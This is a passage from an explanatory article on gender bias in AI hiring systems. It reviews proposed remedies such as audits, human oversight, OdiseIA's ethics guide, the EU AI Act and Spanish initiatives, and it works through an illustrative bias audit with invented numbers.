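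Her answer is undated and doesn't mention bias, but her point about standards applies well to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a framework for managing AI risk in 2023, and the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for managing AI later that year. Both cover how an organisation should arrange the work, but neither specifies how big a gap between men and women is too big.

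The shortage of experts matters less for a simple bias audit, which needs only school arithmetic and someone who knows which numbers to collect. Salazar's claim that organisations underestimate the risks is harder to check because she gives no figures. As co-chief executive of Raight.ai, she also has something to gain if companies believe it.

### Ethics by design

Ethics by design means dealing with ethical risks while planning and building a system. The main argument for it is that late repairs are expensive and unreliable. If a company has trained a hiring system to predict who will stay for five years, changing that goal means finding new data and training the system again. Amazon's engineers tried a smaller repair, changing how their system treated particular words, but still couldn't rule out other proxies for gender.

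Salazar doesn't set out a procedure, but a team building a hiring system could begin by writing down what it wants to predict and who would lose if that measure were unfair. It could then find out how managers made the past decisions in its records, choose the tests the system must pass, and agree on a result that would stop the release. Agreeing early matters because a team that has spent a year on a product will be tempted to set an easier limit once it has seen the scores.

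The medical study that Salazar and Escribano cited in 2021 is good evidence that design choices matter. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, started from the fact that black patients with arthritic knees report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to doctors. They trained a program to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported, instead of the severity grade a doctor would give.

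The doctors' grade accounted for 9 per cent of the racial difference in pain, while the program's predictions accounted for 43 per cent. The X-rays contained signs of a physical problem that the grade did not capture. The program's success also depended on the diversity of the patients in its training data, which supports Salazar's advice about representative samples.

Employers would find this hard to copy because, while patients can say how much pain they are in, a company never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

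### OdiseIA's guide for companies

OdiseIA's most substantial attempt to turn principles into practice is its *GuIA de buenas prácticas en el uso de la inteligencia artificial ética*, a guide from February 2022. The consultancy PwC worked on it for free and sponsored it along with Google and Microsoft. Juan Manuel Belloto, the OdiseIA director in charge, wrote the prologue and thanked Salazar and Benjamins for making the project possible, but the guide's recommendations are not Salazar's own statements.

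Belloto's team identified more than 150 initiatives on ethical AI, analysed 27 of them and picked the eight most common principles. The guide matches each principle with the relevant law and with tools and advice from Google, Microsoft and IBM. It also describes Telefónica's experience. Belloto writes that ethical AI should be free of social stereotypes, including discrimination by race or gender.

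The guide tells companies to manage these principles from a system's planning to its deployment, and to have ethicists and lawyers work with engineers and business staff. Developers should assess privacy risks before they process personal data in ways that could seriously affect people's rights. They should also have a thorough process for finding and correcting inaccurate results. The guide is detailed but does not go as far as providing code. OdiseIA planned to adapt it to ten industries with the help of more than 50 companies.

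The guide is a reasonable response to the lack of standards that Salazar complained about. But much of its advice comes from companies that sell AI, and there is no known evaluation of whether anyone who followed it built a fairer system. The guide isn't specific to women, and neither is any other known OdiseIA guide, report or prize. A developer who wants to test a chatbot for gender bias would get more direct help from the methods that Carrillo Murcia and colleagues developed for the Institute of Women.

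### Can a person catch a biased decision?

Salazar recommends human oversight because people trust AI too much, but that same trust makes them poor overseers. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of AI recommendations, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased by race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90 per cent of the time.

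The experiment was about race, so the figure may differ for sex, and a professional recruiter might be more careful with a real vacancy. Still, the result is a bad sign for any company that relies on a recruiter to glance at a score and approve it. Training may help a little. Participants who first took an implicit association test, which can make people more aware of their own stereotypes, made choices about 13 per cent less biased.

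Oversight would probably work better if recruiters assessed some applications before seeing the scores and had the time and authority to overrule the system. Even then, a recruiter who sees one rejected woman at a time can't tell whether the system is rejecting too many women, so someone also has to count the rejections.

### A bias audit with invented numbers

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs at a company, and its system shortlists 60 of the men and 18 of the women. An auditor starts with the selection rate, the share of each group that gets through:

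men: 60 / 200 = 30 per cent

women: 18 / 100 = 18 per cent

The auditor then divides the lower rate by the higher one:

18 / 30 = 0.6

Women are therefore shortlisted at 60 per cent of the men's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. To reach 0.8, the system would have to shortlist 24 women, six more than it did.

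A ratio below the limit doesn't prove discrimination, because the employer may have a good reason for the gap or the gap may be due to chance. If the system treated men and women alike, a gap at least this big would occur in about one in 40 audits of this size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance would be a much more plausible explanation if 20 men and 10 women had applied and the system had shortlisted six men and two women. The ratio would be 0.67, also below the limit, but shortlisting one more woman would make the rates equal.

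If the company lowers the cut-off score for women until the system shortlists 30 of them, both rates are 30 per cent, the ratio is 1, and the system passes the audit. But suppose the auditor could also find out who was capable of doing the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Shortlisted | 60 (30%) | 30 (30%) |
| Capable applicants | 80 | 40 |
| Capable applicants shortlisted | 56 (70%) | 18 (45%) |
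| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 4 | 12 |

Men and women are equally likely to be capable, yet a capable man has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the shortlist and a capable woman only 45 per cent. This could happen if the system learned mostly from men's CVs and is bad at telling strong female candidates from weak ones. Lowering the cut-off lets in more women, but the additional women are often unsuitable. Interviewers will then find 12 of the 30 shortlisted women unsuitable, against 4 of the 60 men, and may conclude that women are worse at the job.

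An ordinary audit would miss this, because companies don't know which rejected applicants were capable. They could get a rough idea by asking experts to grade a random sample of applications without seeing names or scores. That costs more than counting shortlists, and the experts may be biased too.

### Do audits change anything?

Audits can change a product if the auditor publishes the results and names the company. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the face-classification programs of the three companies audited in *Gender Shades*. All three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

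Relying on employers to publish their own audits has worked less well. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law leaves employers a lot of room to decide that it doesn't apply to them, and a company with a bad result has a reason to do so.

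In their table, Salazar and Escribano call for auditable algorithms. This is a modest demand, because an algorithm can be open to audit for years without anyone auditing it.

### When nobody has recorded applicants' sex

An auditor who doesn't know the applicants' sex can see only that the system in the example shortlisted 78 of 300 people, or 26 per cent. Those 78 could be the 60 men and 18 women of the first audit, or 52 men and 26 women, in which case the system shortlisted 26 per cent of each sex.

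This problem is common in practice, according to IA+Igual, a Spanish project that checks hiring algorithms. Its founder, Marisa Cruzado, described its findings in a conference session that The Standard CIO's *¿Puede la Inteligencia Artificial superar el problema de los sesgos* covered. Many of the tools leave out data on sex or disability because of data-protection law, and these gaps can disadvantage the people the law is meant to protect. Ignoring sex also made the tools less accurate at predicting which employees would leave.

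Cruzado also gave examples of proxies. An employer that prefers people who live nearby or own a car may exclude applicants from poorer areas. She wants human resources departments to learn what to ask a supplier before they buy a system, and she thinks there is time because few Spanish companies use AI widely in human resources.

A company that acts on her finding about accuracy by giving its system data on sex, so that it predicts resignations better, may score women lower because they are women. It is safer to keep that data out of the system and store it in a separate file that only the auditor can use.

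Data-protection law is a better excuse for leaving out disability than for leaving out sex. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, sex is ordinary personal data, which a company can process if it has a lawful reason and collects no more than it needs. Health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation are in a special category with much tighter limits.

The EU's AI Act makes an exception for this special category, letting the provider of a high-risk system use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, such as artificial or anonymous records, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete it after correcting the bias. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in 2026, would extend the exception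 to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. An auditor needs the exception to check how a system treats women from ethnic minorities, but not to compare men with women.

### Law, certification and the Spanish agencies

Salazar has wanted legislation since at least 2021. The AI Act makes several of her remedies compulsory for high-risk systems, including those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, examine their data for bias, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use such systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

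The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready, which fits Salazar's answer to MIT Sloan Management Review. Ordinary laws against sex discrimination still apply in the meantime, but a rejected applicant may find it hard to prove her case without the records that the AI Act will require.

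Even then, the law won't guarantee an independent audit. Providers of hiring systems will be able to check their own compliance, so a certificate of conformity will often be based only on the company's own assessment.

Spain's regulatory sandbox was meant to prepare companies for these rules. In 2025 the government chose 12 high-risk systems for it, from fields including employment and biometrics, and AESIA later published 16 guides based on the work. The guides could give smaller companies some of the expertise that Salazar says is scarce. But they are not evidence that systems became less biased. The companies also volunteered, so they were probably more careful than average.

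Even less is known about the National AI Seal, whose design the World Economic Forum lists among Salazar's projects. No published criteria for measuring bias have been found, nor any list of systems that have earned the seal. Its value will depend on whether independent auditors test the systems and whether a system can lose the seal if it changes after certification.

AESIA's work on women is also at an early stage. It set up a working group on women and AI with the Institute of Women to help eliminate gender bias in AI systems and tackle technology-related violence against women. The University of Deusto, which has a staff member in the group, said in July 2026 that the group's recommendations would inform public policy, but did not report any. There is no evidence that Salazar belongs to the group.

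### Should people agree on their values first?

Salazar's latest project, OdiseIA4Human, addresses a step that comes before audits or laws. OdiseIA and OdiseIA4Good launched it on 5 October 2026, calling for "human–human alignment", in which people agree on which values to protect, what limits to set and what future to build before they ask technology to align with human values. The phrase is the organisations' own, but Salazar similarly called in the announcement for society to align on the future it wants.

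The hiring audit shows why this could matter. One person may consider a system fair if it shortlists men and women at the same rate, and another if capable men and capable women have the same chance of being shortlisted. Suppose that half of the men who apply are capable but only 40 per cent of the women, perhaps because the company's advertisements put capable women off. A system that made no mistakes would shortlist 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. To make the rates equal, it would have to reject capable men or shortlist unsuitable women, and better engineering would not remove that choice.

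But people have argued about fairness for centuries, and parliaments passed laws against sex discrimination without waiting for everyone to agree. A company could also use the lack of agreement as an excuse to do nothing. A more practical remedy would be to make each company publish which measure of fairness it has chosen and why, so that others can object.

OdiseIA4Human's plans consist of a report on AI and work between 2027 and 2030, a competition to invent future professions, an international community and a summit on 23 February 2027. The competition absorbs the GenIA prizes, which Salazar's university runs with the consultancy Deloitte. The plans don't include a way of reaching agreement, and the announcement doesn't mention bias or women.

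### A programme written for women

Dones en Xarxa ("Women on the Net"), a Spanish group that has promoted women's use of digital technology for more than twenty years, published 14 much more specific proposals in March 2025. Muñoz Santamaría (2025) developed them from interviews and sessions with experts in technology and equality. In *Una inteligencia artificial alineada con los derechos de las mujeres*, she argues that women are half the population and that bias against them should be discussed specifically, not just under general terms like "bias" or "minorities".

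Several overlap with Salazar's remedies. Muñoz Santamaría also wants companies to check for bias at every stage, include human oversight and be open about how their systems work, and she wants faster application of the AI Act. But where Salazar usually speaks of bias in general, Muñoz Santamaría says what each remedy should do for women:

- Companies and public bodies should split all data about people by sex.
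- Design teams should include or consult experts on sex discrimination and violence against women.
- Women should help decide what AI systems are for, as well as help build them.
- AI ethics committees should set measurable goals for avoiding discrimination against women.
- Governments should pay for AI tools that advance women's rights, for instance by improving services for victims of violence.

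The demand for data split by sex is the most useful of these, because meeting it would fix the gap that IA+Igual found. None of Salazar's known statements about bias includes it. Her advice to use representative data isn't a substitute, since a company can train a system on equal numbers of men and women and still keep no record of whom it rejects.

Muñoz Santamaría is less convincing when she asks for a certificate that guarantees an AI system has no gender bias. The system in the invented audit would pass a test of equal shortlisting rates while overlooking more than half of the capable women. An accurate certificate could list only the tests a system passed, whose data they used and when they were run.
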